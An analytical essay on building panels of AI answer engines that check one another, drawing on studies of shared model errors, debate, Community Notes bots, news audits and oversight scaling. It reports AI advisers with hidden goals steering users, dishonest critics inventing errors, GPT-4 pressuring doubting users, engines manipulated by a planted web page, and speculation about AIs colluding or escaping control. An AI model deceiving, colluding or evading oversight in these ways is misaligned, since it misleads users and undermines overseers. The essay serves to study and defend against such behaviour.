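| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some of the excess may come from the questions, because exam writers include tempting wrong options that people fall for too. The cause hardly matters for a panel, because the user sees engines agreeing on a false answer either way. If a rival is also wrong on seven in ten of the questions Engine A gets wrong, as in the example above, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, about four in ten of Engine A's errors will produce no disagreement.

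The figures also show that choosing engines from different companies can help only a little. In the Helm data, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often than two otherwise similar models from different companies. When both models were one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between models) more accurate than average, the rate rose by 13 to 14 points. In the HuggingFace data, sharing a company added about 7 points, sharing a basic design added 8, and being accurate added 5. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

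Models from different companies can also make almost identical errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no published connection between the two. Anyone assembling a panel of engines should therefore use questions with known answers to check whether the engines make the same mistakes, instead of relying on brand names.

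These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, which answered exam questions from memory. Today's models are more capable, so their errors may overlap more. But engines that search different indexes can find different facts, which an exam doesn't test. A panel would have to measure shared errors on the questions its users ask, including how often every engine leaves out the same trial.

Models also tend to give higher marks to models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key, and found an average correlation of 0.84 between the marks and the judge's similarity to the model it was marking. Part of this arose because accurate models resemble one another, but the link remained for every judge after the team controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct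 and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

The bias also appeared between models from different families, so taking the judge from a company with no engine on the panel doesn't fully remove it. The panel's operator should also check that the judge's errors don't resemble one engine's more than another's.

### Whether models hold their ground

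A critic that finds a real error must also stand by it, and a 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues suggests that whether models do so depends on the audience. The researchers first established each model's opinion on moral questions by asking repeatedly and in different words. They then asked the model to choose a side to defend before a judge whose described character suggested the opposite view. Models often switched to the side the judge was likely to favour, but rarely switched when they were told nothing about the judge.

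The models had been told to win, so switching was partly a sensible tactic, and opinions on moral dilemmas may be easier to give up than facts about a liver trial. Still, a commercial critic designed to please users has a similar reason to switch. If a user writes, "I've taken this for years and feel great, so it's safe, isn't it?", the panel could pass on only the question of whether nightly use is safe, so that the critics can't tailor their answers to the user's opinion.

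It may also be hard to tell from an argument whether the model that wrote it agrees with it. Models won more debates when they defended their own opinions. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, it more often rated the ones that contradicted the model's opinion as clearer, more relevant and better supported. A well-argued critique is therefore weak evidence that the model believes its objection.

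In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, copies of one model that were in the minority gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, even when the copies with the right answer had started out more confident. Giving extra weight to confident engines would therefore not protect a correct dissenter once discussion had begun. The panel should keep each engine's first answer visible if the engine later changes it.

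A critic may also persist in its objections for a bad reason. Kenton and colleagues instructed some of their models to mislead. Solvers told to give wrong answers did so at first, but learned during training that correct answers won more often. With the weakened judge, however, the critic kept claiming arithmetic errors that didn't exist throughout training, and the judge kept accepting those claims.

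A dishonest critic may therefore be harder to correct than a dishonest solver. On a panel, such a critic could discredit a sound answer even if every other engine were honest. One precaution is to have another engine check the disputed point without seeing the objection. If Engine B says that a trial found liver damage, Engine C can search for trials of the supplement's effects on the liver. An engine that searches independently provides better evidence than one that reads Engine B's critique and agrees.

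These experiments also give little reason to let engines argue at length. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that, in its successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Batra and colleagues found that extra rounds also make engines lose their independence.

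However, in most of these tests everyone could see the whole problem from the start, so a rebuttal couldn't reveal a missing fact. In contrast, Engine A's reply about the supplement revealed that the trial used twice the labelled dose, which Engine B had left out. One reply is therefore worth keeping. If it raises a new factual dispute, the panel can run another search instead of another round of argument.

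## Evidence from answer engines in use

Several companies already run products that do part of a panel's work, though none of the products below covers the whole process. Auditors have also tested many of the engines that a panel would use.

| Product | Do engines criticise one another? | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Model Council | No. Three models answer separately and a fourth merges the answers | One answer, with notes on where the models agree and differ |
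| Microsoft's Council | No. Two models answer separately and a judge model compares the reports | Both reports and a summary |
| Microsoft's Critique | In one direction. Claude reviews a draft by GPT | The revised report |
| Fact-checking bots on X | No. Each bot checks a post when a user asks | A public reply |
| AI-written Community Notes on X | No. AI systems propose notes and people rate them | Notes that raters with different views find helpful |

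### Products that merge or compare answers

Perplexity launched Model Council in February 2026 for subscribers to its Max plan. *Perplexity Launches "Model Council" to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models* names Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 among the models that answer. In the supplement example, the fourth model would receive Engine B's answer along with Engine A's, but nobody would ask Engine A why it had left out the liver results. The user would learn of them only if the fourth model included them.

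The product treats disagreement as a reason for the user to slow down and agreement as a reason for confidence. Engelland warns in *Why consensus is not verification* that models often agree because they share blind spots, but ends the article by telling executives that agreement among their AI advisers is a "green light".

Microsoft's Researcher, a tool that writes long reports for office workers, has a feature called Council that keeps the full reports from two models. According to Microsoft's help page, it also provides a summary that lists what each model uniquely contributes. A user would find an omission in that list. If only one report mentioned the liver trial, for example, the trial would be listed as that model's contribution.

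Critique is closer to a panel because one model checks another's work. The launch post, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), describes a reviewer that looks for unreliable sources, gaps in coverage and key claims without precise citations, then writes an improved report. Microsoft presents this as a step before delivery, so the user gets a better report but doesn't see the reviewer's objections. If Claude, the reviewer, cut a sound statement by mistake, the user could not easily tell.

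Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 complex research tasks. Compared with the single-model version of Researcher, Critique gained 2.58 points for factual accuracy, less than it gained for breadth and depth (3.33) or presentation (3.04). An OpenAI model graded the reports. Models tend to mark similar models generously, so a grader from a third company would have been more convincing. Microsoft's post gives no test results for Council and no count of how often the reviewer changed something that was already right.

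### Fact-checking bots on X

Users of X can tag an AI bot under a post and ask whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 such requests in English, sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Evidently, many people will ask for a check when asking takes only a few words.

The replies can also change people's beliefs. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks shifted the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. This is close to the test missing from the debate experiments, although participants read a fact-check of a social media post rather than one engine's criticism of another's answer.

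Reactions to Grok's fact-checks divided along party lines when people knew that Grok had written them, while reactions to Perplexity's did not. People who ask Grok for checks are also much more likely to be Republicans, and people who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. If people can choose the critic, they may therefore choose one they expect to agree with. A panel could show the evidence for an objection first and name the engine that raised it only on request.

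*Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about and found a median reply time of 59 seconds. About 84% of the posts had no note at all from Community Notes, X's older system, and Grok had given about thirty answers for every post with a note on display. *Asking Grok* (2026) likewise found little overlap between the two systems.

X's scoring software also never displays notes saying that a post is accurate. Volunteers had written 2,981 such notes on the queried posts, 27% of all the notes on those posts. Readers therefore can't tell a post that volunteers checked and found accurate from one that nobody checked. A panel should avoid this by showing when a critic has checked and found nothing wrong.

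### Community Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose Community Notes, while people's ratings still decide which notes appear. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts by the end of March, or 7.4% of all notes written in those seven months. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes that readers saw, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

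By June, a single system, the Community Writer, was writing 52% of the displayed notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues at SpaceXAI, describes the system. It drafts its notes with two versions of Grok, which SpaceXAI also makes. Someone who asks Grok about a post and then finds a note that agrees may therefore be reading Grok's output twice.

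X keeps the kind of record that a panel would need. It gives each AI writer a hit rate, which counts notes that raters found helpful, unhelpful or neither:

hit rate = (helpful − unhelpful) / (helpful + unhelpful + undecided)

A writer's hit rate is the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful, so a writer can't succeed by objecting to everything. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Human writers' notes are rated helpful 10.4% of the time and unhelpful 9.0% of the time, a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that rate couldn't access X's longer lists of candidate posts, which require at least 5%.

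However, the hit rate measures approval, and the Community Writer is optimized for approval at every stage. One version of Grok has extra training on Community Notes data. A second model picks the draft that raters are most likely to find helpful, and a third deletes notes that seem unlikely to win enough support. Such a system could learn to avoid true corrections that one political side dislikes.

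Evidence on whether AI notes are better than human ones is mixed. R Street found that raters approved AI notes for display more than twice as often as human notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts and found the opposite, with 18.0% of human notes reaching display against 13.1% of their AI system's. But the AI notes arrived later and so collected fewer ratings. *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?*, another write-up of the same test, reports that individual raters preferred the AI notes, whatever their politics. Columbia Journalism Review notes that quality also depends heavily on how each developer designs its bot.

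Displayed notes affect behaviour. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, but people can stop sharing a post without changing their minds about it.

AI checkers may also drive out human ones. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw no need to offer an alternative, but people may instead have been slower or have stopped trying. Indicator's *Grok is this true?* describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou, who estimated that note requests, contributors, notes and ratings fell below their earlier trends in the three months after Grok arrived. If volunteers leave, X will have fewer people to notice an error that several AI systems share.

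### How much there is to catch

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test conducted with NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. The team took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In July 2026, they asked six chatbots all 30 questions. Every chatbot corrected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time.

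Chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries usually debunked the story, while Bing's usually didn't. A panel inside a chatbot would therefore miss many of the people who most need one, because they use a search engine instead.

Some false answers included a reason to doubt them. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, the chatbot mentioned that it couldn't find official confirmation. A critic could help the reader by moving that caveat to the top.

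Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started a longer test. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), its staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. No model repeated the core misinformation behind the most sensitive questions. The more common faults were out-of-date facts and missing context. Several models gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. When several engines leave out the same exception, the others may leave it out too.

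Other audits found far more faults. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers about the news in 14 languages, and DW reports the main figures. Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) gives Forum AI's election results.

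| Auditor | Subject | Broader measure of failure | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR and NewsGuard | State propaganda | About 25% didn't fully debunk the story | Not counted separately |
| EBU | News | Almost 50% had a significant issue | 20% had major errors |
| Forum AI | US elections | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources | Nearly 36% had at least one |

The range from 25% to 90% comes partly from differences in the questions and partly from differences in the standard used to judge the answers. A critic that applied Forum AI's standard would object to nine in ten election answers, and users would soon stop reading the objections. If it reported only factual errors, it would object to about a third, but would miss answers that mislead by emphasis.

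Auditors choose questions that they expect to cause trouble, so these figures don't measure the error rate of everyday answers. Google told NPR that the test questions were "rare" and that many of the answers counted as failures had given useful context and links. Its point about the questions is fair, but someone who has just seen a false story online may ask exactly this kind of question.

Checking citations is a more routine task. NPR mentions a Washington University in St. Louis study that found about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources. Only a small fraction of those claims were fabrications. The rest lacked citations, so software that flagged every unsupported claim would mostly flag poor referencing.

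### When one engine is right and another is wrong

A panel is useful only where its engines differ. NPR's average doesn't show whether the chatbots failed on the same questions, so it can't be used to work out how often they differ.

Some posts on X drew verdicts from both Grok and Perplexity. Renault and colleagues found that the two bots agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. At least one bot must have been wrong in each of those cases, so reading the second reply would have alerted a user to an error, though not to which bot was wrong.

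Partial disagreement between bots is harder to interpret, because some of it probably reflects claims that careful people would also grade differently. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, but the fact-checkers' ratings matched one another only 64.0% of the time.

With more engines, disagreement becomes the normal result. Lenz Research's *Beyond Benchmarks* had five leading models grade 1,000 claims that users had submitted to Lenz's fact-checking service, and the models were not unanimous on 63% of them. That figure overstates how often individual models diverge. If each model independently gave the usual grade 82% of the time, the five would still fail to agree on 63% of claims (1 − 0.82⁵ = 0.63).

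An earlier version of the study, *Frontier LLMs disagree on 67% of real-world fact-checks*, also measured how far apart the grades were. The models graded each claim true, mostly true, misleading or false, and on 34% of claims two of them were at least two grades apart. A panel that warned users about every disagreement would do so on nearly two thirds of claims like these. Warning only about the wider gaps would halve that. Lenz's users presumably submit claims they already doubt, so these rates may not apply to other claims.

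The direction of the engines' errors also matters. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, almost a quarter of all answers failed a neutrality check. ChatGPT's failures leaned left 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's 5 times, while Grok's leaned right 4 times as often as left. Perplexity's Model Council is made up of models from the first three families, so their agreement on political questions could reflect a shared slant. Adding Grok would introduce an opposing slant, but Grok also made the most factual errors about elections, in nearly 52% of its answers. It might still be useful as a critic if something else checked its facts.

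Models from one company can also give different answers. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing fact-checks of them. In one case, Grok and one Gemini model corrected their answers once the fact-check was online, while two other Gemini models stayed wrong. Checking their answers against the corrected Gemini model would have caught the error, although the same company, with the same commercial interests, would have owned both the checker and the models it checked.

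### One web page, several wrong answers

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, planted a single web page about hot dogs, and several engines changed their answers. In a May 2026 interview for On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, he called AI search "surprisingly easy to manipulate" in ways that older Google search wasn't. He also described concerns that people would exploit this to spread misinformation or promote their own businesses. Google told the programme that nobody was available for an interview.

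The companies repair individual answers. When NPR reported the questions the engines had failed, Google replied that it had already updated some of the answers, and Bing stopped producing summaries for the queries NPR shared. These repairs help the next person who asks the same question, but they don't stop someone from planting another page.

Engines on a panel can all find the same bad page, even if they have different owners, training and search indexes. Suppose the supplement's maker published an article claiming that the six-month trial had used contaminated samples. Engine A would cite it, Engine C might find it independently, and Engine B might withdraw a correct objection. The user would then see three engines agree because of one company's article.

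NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a political persuasion researcher at the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often on subjects where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In NPR's test, sources aligned with the governments concerned appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones.

Critics should therefore count independent sources instead of engines, and trace a claim to where it first appeared. ChatGPT traced a claim this way in the NPR test when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president. It replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited petition data. A long list of citations does not show that the sources are independent. In *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues,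 2025), 12 of 21 experts complained that engines cited several pages with the same content as if they were separate sources.

### Leaving the checking to the user

In 2024, Venkit and colleagues watched those experts use Perplexity, Bing Copilot and YouChat. Each expert asked technical questions and loaded ones, such as "Why should zoos exist?" Some of the loaded questions matched the expert's own opinion and others opposed it. Nineteen of the 21 experts noticed that the answers tended to support whichever side the question implied. One pointed out that an answer had given only one side even though its sources discussed both.

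The experts checked these one-sided answers less when the question matched their opinion, opening an average of 0.48 sources, compared with 1.72 when it opposed their opinion. With ordinary Google results, they opened 3.8 sources per query. The sample was small, and the engines have changed a great deal since. Most participants were researchers or doctoral students who knew they were being watched, so ordinary users may well check less. If a panel puts its objections behind a link, people will probably open them least often when they already agree with the answer, so a serious objection should appear beside the answer.

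Rewording the question neutrally before passing it on would help here too, because otherwise every engine may argue for zoos and none will object.

Perplexity, Microsoft and X could find out from their own records whether people read a second opinion and act on it, but they publish little about this. Microsoft's launch post reports the quality of the finished text. Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer's notes received 55% of all views of displayed notes, but a view only means that a note was on someone's screen, so this figure doesn't measure whether people believed the notes.

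Users who suspect a problem often ask the same engine about it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group staff used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers recorded all 4,339 prompts and examined how the model responded when the consultants questioned its advice. It first added statistics and other material supporting its original conclusion. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be thorough, but kept the same conclusion. After further challenges, it mixed appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its rapport with them.

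A model should defend a correct answer, but GPT-4 also defended wrong ones, and when the consultants pressed harder, they got more rhetoric instead of a better test of the advice. Newer models may respond differently. But the consultants were professionals with a reason to get the decision right, and most users of an answer engine will have less time and less practice at spotting a weak argument.

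How the user asks may affect the quality of the answer. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually improve on a first answer if the user asks them to look at the evidence and sources and summarise again. That request doesn't dispute the first answer, so it doesn't prompt the model to defend it. But it can't bring in a source that the engine's search will never find.

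The consulting study recommends separate "judge agents" that criticise a model's output and raise counterpoints, though it didn't test any. With such an agent, someone who doubted Engine A's advice about the supplement would not have to argue with Engine A.

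## When correction outpaces misleading answers

A panel corrects less when it misses misleading answers, when users don't read its notes, and when the notes don't convince them. These losses multiply, so even a panel with excellent critics can correct little. The calculation below illustrates this with round numbers rather than measurements, though the experiments on people and models give some idea of how realistic those numbers are.

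### Three critics and a blind spot

Suppose three critics check every answer, and each catches 60% of the misleading ones. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same answer only 6.4% of the time, so together they catch

1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%

Now suppose the critics all miss the same half of misleading answers, perhaps because none of their search indexes contains the relevant trial. The panel then catches 93.6% of the other half, or 46.8% of all misleading answers. Adding more critics with the same blind spot could never raise this above 50%.

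Part of that drop occurs simply because each critic now catches only 30% of misleading answers overall. A fairer comparison holds each critic's overall rate at 60%. If the blind spot covers 30% of misleading answers, each critic has to catch six sevenths of the rest, and the panel catches about 70% of the total. If the blind spot covers 40%, each critic must catch everything outside it, so three critics do no better than one.

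If 30% of users read the note and half of them change their minds, the panel corrects 15% of the false beliefs that its critics catch. It prevents 14% of the harm without the blind spot and 7% with it. Even perfect critics would prevent only 15%. Once critics are this good, doubling the number of users who read the notes would prevent far more harm than improving the critics further.

### Counting false alarms

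Suppose also that 5% of answers are misleading, and that each critic wrongly flags 10% of sound answers, again independently. The table covers 1,000 answers, each read by one user who believes it. The last two columns assume that users are as likely to heed a wrong objection as a right one.

| Flags needed for a warning | Misleading answers with a warning (of 50) | Sound answers with a warning (of 950) | Warnings that are right | False beliefs corrected | True beliefs lost |
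|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 47 | 257 | 15% | 7.0 | 38.6 |
| Two | 32 | 27 | 55% | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Three | 11 | 1 | 92% | 1.6 | 0.1 |

If one flag is enough to trigger a warning, users lose more than five true beliefs for every false one they give up. A single critic would do less damage, because its warnings would be right 24% of the time. Requiring two flags cuts detection of misleading answers to 65% but makes the panel slightly beneficial. Requiring all three gives the largest net benefit, although the panel then misses nearly four fifths of misleading answers.

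More generally, a panel corrects more beliefs than it damages when

m × D × h > (1 − m) × F × g

Here m is the share of answers that mislead, D is the share of those that get a warning, and F is the share of sound answers that get one. h is the share of users who change their minds after reading a correct warning, and g is the share who do so after a mistaken one. If h and g are equal, the one-flag rule does more good than harm only where more than about 22% of answers mislead, while the two-flag rule does so above about 4%. A panel could therefore use a looser rule on subjects where engines often mislead and a stricter one elsewhere.

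This treats all mistakes as equally bad. Someone who wrongly believes that a supplement is safe may damage their liver, while someone who wrongly doubts it may only sleep badly. If a false belief did five and a half times as much harm as a lost true one, the one-flag rule would prevent as much harm as it caused.

Critics can make the same mistakes about sound answers as well as misleading ones. If all three wrongly flag the same sound answers, requiring two flags for a warning removes none of the false alarms, and only 25% of warnings are correct.

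### The calculation with measured numbers

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, ran an experiment that provides data for both sides of the inequality. Each of the 120 participants made four decisions with an AI adviser, such as choosing one of three simulated investment funds. In two of these decisions, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a worse fund with a high fee. Some participants also had a "warden", a weaker model that read the conversation and could send them private warnings. The adviser never saw the warnings, so it couldn't reply to them.

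With a warden, participants made the choice that the dishonest adviser wanted 30.4% of the time, down from 65.4% without one. But the warden also raised suspicion of honest advisers, and the rate of good decisions in those conversations fell by 8.6 percentage points. In hiring decisions, the warden often mistook an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering.

These figures give a break-even point of

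8.6 / (35.0 + 8.6) = 20%

If fewer than one adviser in five were dishonest, this warden would spoil more decisions than it saved. If 5% were dishonest, it would prevent about 18 bad decisions in every 1,000 conversations, but also about 82 good ones. The actual harm is probably smaller than this suggests. In one task, participants decided whether to give a coding assistant access to their files. Those who grew wary of an honest assistant usually offered it the specific files it needed instead of refusing.

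The warden prevented over half of the steering, compared with 14% in the illustrative calculation. It had two advantages over a note on an answer. Its warnings arrived mid-conversation, where participants could hardly miss them, and participants already had the fund details or candidate profiles they needed to check the advice.

A panel also has to keep up if engines become more misleading. If it prevents 14% of the harm, a 16% rise in the number of misled users cancels out the benefit. If it prevents as large a share as the warden did, the number would have to more than double to cancel it out.

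### Critics that can match the misleader

With current models, a critic weaker than the misleader seems to prevent most of the deception that would otherwise succeed, although a critic can't find the fault in an answer it doesn't understand. Wachowiak and colleagues also used models to simulate the users, in 14 kinds of decision. Dishonest advisers succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the simulated user, and 10.8% with one as capable as the adviser. Gemma 3 4B, a very small open model, gave one of the best balances between stopping dishonest advisers and leaving honest ones alone. These results are weaker evidence than the ones from people, because no single model predicted people's decisions well.

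Larger gaps may be another matter. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a weaker model could oversee a stronger one. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the weaker player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

so a player who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. But a lead in general ability may give a larger or smaller lead in a particular task. The team therefore had models of different strengths play four games, each between an overseer and a model trying to defeat oversight. They took general ability from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

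| Game | What the overseen model tries to do | Oversight succeeds at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Pass as an ordinary villager while eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Win the judge over, even to a wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

The estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so a long chain can fail even if each check is fairly reliable.

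Debate's 51.7% is close to useless because a judge who guesses is right half the time, although it looks much better than the results from the other games. More encouragingly, on three of the four question sets in the debate game, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters won no more often. That fits the debates run by Carro and colleagues, which helped people more than they helped most model judges. A panel with a limited budget should therefore spend it on the judge first.

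The coding game is the closest match to a flaw hidden in a long answer. As models became more capable, they improved faster at planting backdoors than at finding them. This was because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, not because they disguised them better. Even the strongest succeeded only slightly more than half the time against the weakest checkers. The 10% figure depends on fitted lines that Engels and colleagues assumed would never level off, so it is a reason for caution about very large capability gaps but doesn't measure their effect.

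On simple tasks, extra ability eventually stops helping. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however intelligent they are. Checking whether a trial report contains a quoted sentence is similar, because no amount of skill can put a missing sentence into the report. A panel can therefore protect a weak critic by reducing disputes to checks of this kind, but this protection fails against an obfuscated argument.

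### Errors that differ

Even when models often make the same mistakes, there may be few questions that all of them get wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

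The majority was therefore wrong on 15.7% of questions, but every model missed the answer on only 1.6%. On the other 14.1%, at least one model had the right answer and could have objected. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, which are common when 15 models choose from a few options. Even so, a panel that reports minority objections can correct errors that a majority vote would hide.

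This is a problem for the two-flag rule, which discards a lone critic's objection even when it is correct. A better approach is to have another engine search independently after a single objection. If it finds the same evidence, that counts as the second flag. This keeps out most invented objections without requiring two critics to notice the omission unprompted.

The engines' confidence won't reveal the blind spot. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic on difficult science questions and found that they were highly confident in many of the wrong answers they shared. On six of the 46 questions, all four models were wrong. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the result is a reason not to dismiss a hesitant critic just because the others sound sure.

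Checks that don't rely on a language model would shrink the blind spot most. For example, a program that searched a public registry of clinical trials could find a study that no engine's index contained. The blind spot would grow if engines started sharing search indexes, or if one company's planted article reached all of them.

### A reason to speak up

Capable critics with different knowledge don't help if they stay silent. In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), Cody Rushing doubts that rival AIs would expose one another. The essay is about AIs far more capable than today's answer engines. These AIs outperform people at every job that can be done remotely and try to convince officials of particular falsehoods. Rushing sees some hope in a competing AI that is equally persuasive and wants to reveal the lie, but isn't convinced that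 rivals would want to or be in a position to. AIs with different goals might still collude to maintain a falsehood.

The owners of engines on a panel have a mostly commercial motive to object to one another's answers, and that motive is stronger when their interests are opposed. Objecting also carries risks. Forethought notes that anyone who publishes reliability ratings may be sued, and that people and companies who score badly have an incentive to discredit the ratings or launch rival ones. It suggests publishing the method and letting outsiders inspect individual assessments.

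A panel could also pay critics. Suppose an objection earns 1 unit if the judge upholds it and costs c units if the judge rejects it. A critic whose objection has a probability p of success gains on average only if

p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong objection, a checking engine should object when it is more likely than not to be right, and with a penalty of 3, when it is at least 75% sure. The panel can control false alarms by setting a low penalty for health questions and a higher one for trivia. This works only if the judge is reliable. Otherwise, the penalty system rewards judge hacking, where engines exploit the judge's mistakes.

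Rushing ends with the point that a deceptive AI may need to succeed only occasionally, while people have to be vigilant all the time. The worked example partly supports this. Even critics that catch 93.6% of misleading answers would have a 73% chance of missing at least one of 20 attempts. But an engine that made 20 attempts would almost certainly be caught too, and a public record could make getting caught damaging. The record offers less protection against an engine that has learned where the panel's blind spot is, since it could mislead people there for years without being caught.

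### Access to the user

Rushing also doubts whether a rival could reach the person at all. In the essay's main example, an AI convinces a politician that a trusted adviser is working against them. The politician also hears worrying remarks from a colleague, reads a critical think-tank report and receives angry emails from constituents, all of which trace back to the same AI. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest arguments available. Because the AI summarises what the politician reads, a good counterargument may never reach them intact, even though nobody has blocked it.

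A critic therefore needs to see the question and the answer, and needs screen space that the answering engine doesn't control. Rushing recommends placing AIs with conflicting goals where they can catch one another's lies and report them to people. The essay also advises governments against giving many copies of one AI a large shared memory, which would help the copies coordinate.

For most users, access depends on whoever makes the app, browser or phone. An engine's owner could cut off access by blocking extensions or forbidding other services to process its answers. Privacy is another obstacle, since someone who asks about their liver may not want three companies to read the conversation. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest running the warden on the user's device. That seems feasible if a model as small as Gemma 3 4B can do the job, although it would need a search tool to find a missing trial.

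### Claims that a critic can check

In the warden experiment, steering fell most in the investment task, by 45 percentage points. It fell least in the hiring task, by 19 points, and that drop wasn't statistically significant. One plausible reason is that a fund's fees and chances of a payout are numbers, while choosing between two candidates takes judgement.

Engines can make their answers easier or harder to check. Forethought proposes a "pedantic mode" in which an engine avoids statements a careful reader could interpret as false. A tester would list every claim a reader could reasonably take from the answer and check each one against sources. Engine A's "Yes, for most healthy adults" could then fail the check even if it was meant to cover only eight weeks.

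Forethought also describes "provenance tracing", which would automate the search for a claim's original source and detect sources that only cite one another. Tracing is easiest when an engine retrieves documents and keeps a record of them. If an engine answers from memory, outsiders may need its owner's help to trace a claim.

Neither tool helps much when nobody agrees on what a good answer is. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) contrasts forecasting, where events eventually reveal who was right, with conceptual research, where an explanation can feel satisfying without making anything clearer. Developers who train a tool on people's approval in such areas may unknowingly produce something persuasive that steers users away from the truth, a problem the essay calls epistemic misalignment.

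A commenter on *AI for epistemics* (2026), a companion essay, thinks this imbalance already exists. The commenter says AI is improving rapidly where feedback is quick and easy to get, as in mathematics, programming and manipulating people, but still can't trust it to judge whether a paper in an unfamiliar field reaches reasonable conclusions. If that is right, misleading answers will improve faster than criticism on the questions where users most need help. Another commenter expects models' general reasoning to catch up as they get better at monitoring their own thinking.

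### Users who heed the right notes

It is important that people accept correct objections more often than mistaken ones. Persuading them to take more notice of warnings in general raises both h and g, which makes a harmful panel more harmful. Suppose readers of the notes accept half of the correct objections but only a fifth of the mistaken ones. Under the two-flag rule, the panel still corrects 4.9 false beliefs per 1,000 answers, but the number of true beliefs lost falls from 4.0 to 1.6. The one-flag rule remains harmful, with 15 true beliefs lost for every 7 false ones corrected.

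Rushing lists several ways someone might react to watching two AIs argue. They might work out a procedure for settling such disputes, or notice that one AI is wrong and trust it less. They might also stop trusting any AI, become attached to one, or dismiss the argument as an ordinary glitch. Rushing expects people who distrust capable AIs to lose out to competitors who rely on them, because checking takes time. A panel would reduce that competitive pressure by making checks fast.

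One proposal for helping users tell good arguments from bad is to identify persuasion techniques that work better for true claims than for false ones. Researchers would train one AI to argue for both true and false claims, and a second to spot patterns that distinguish the two kinds of argument. Using techniques that work equally well for false claims would then count against an argument. This would give the first AI an incentive, when arguing for a true claim, to use techniques that work only for true claims.

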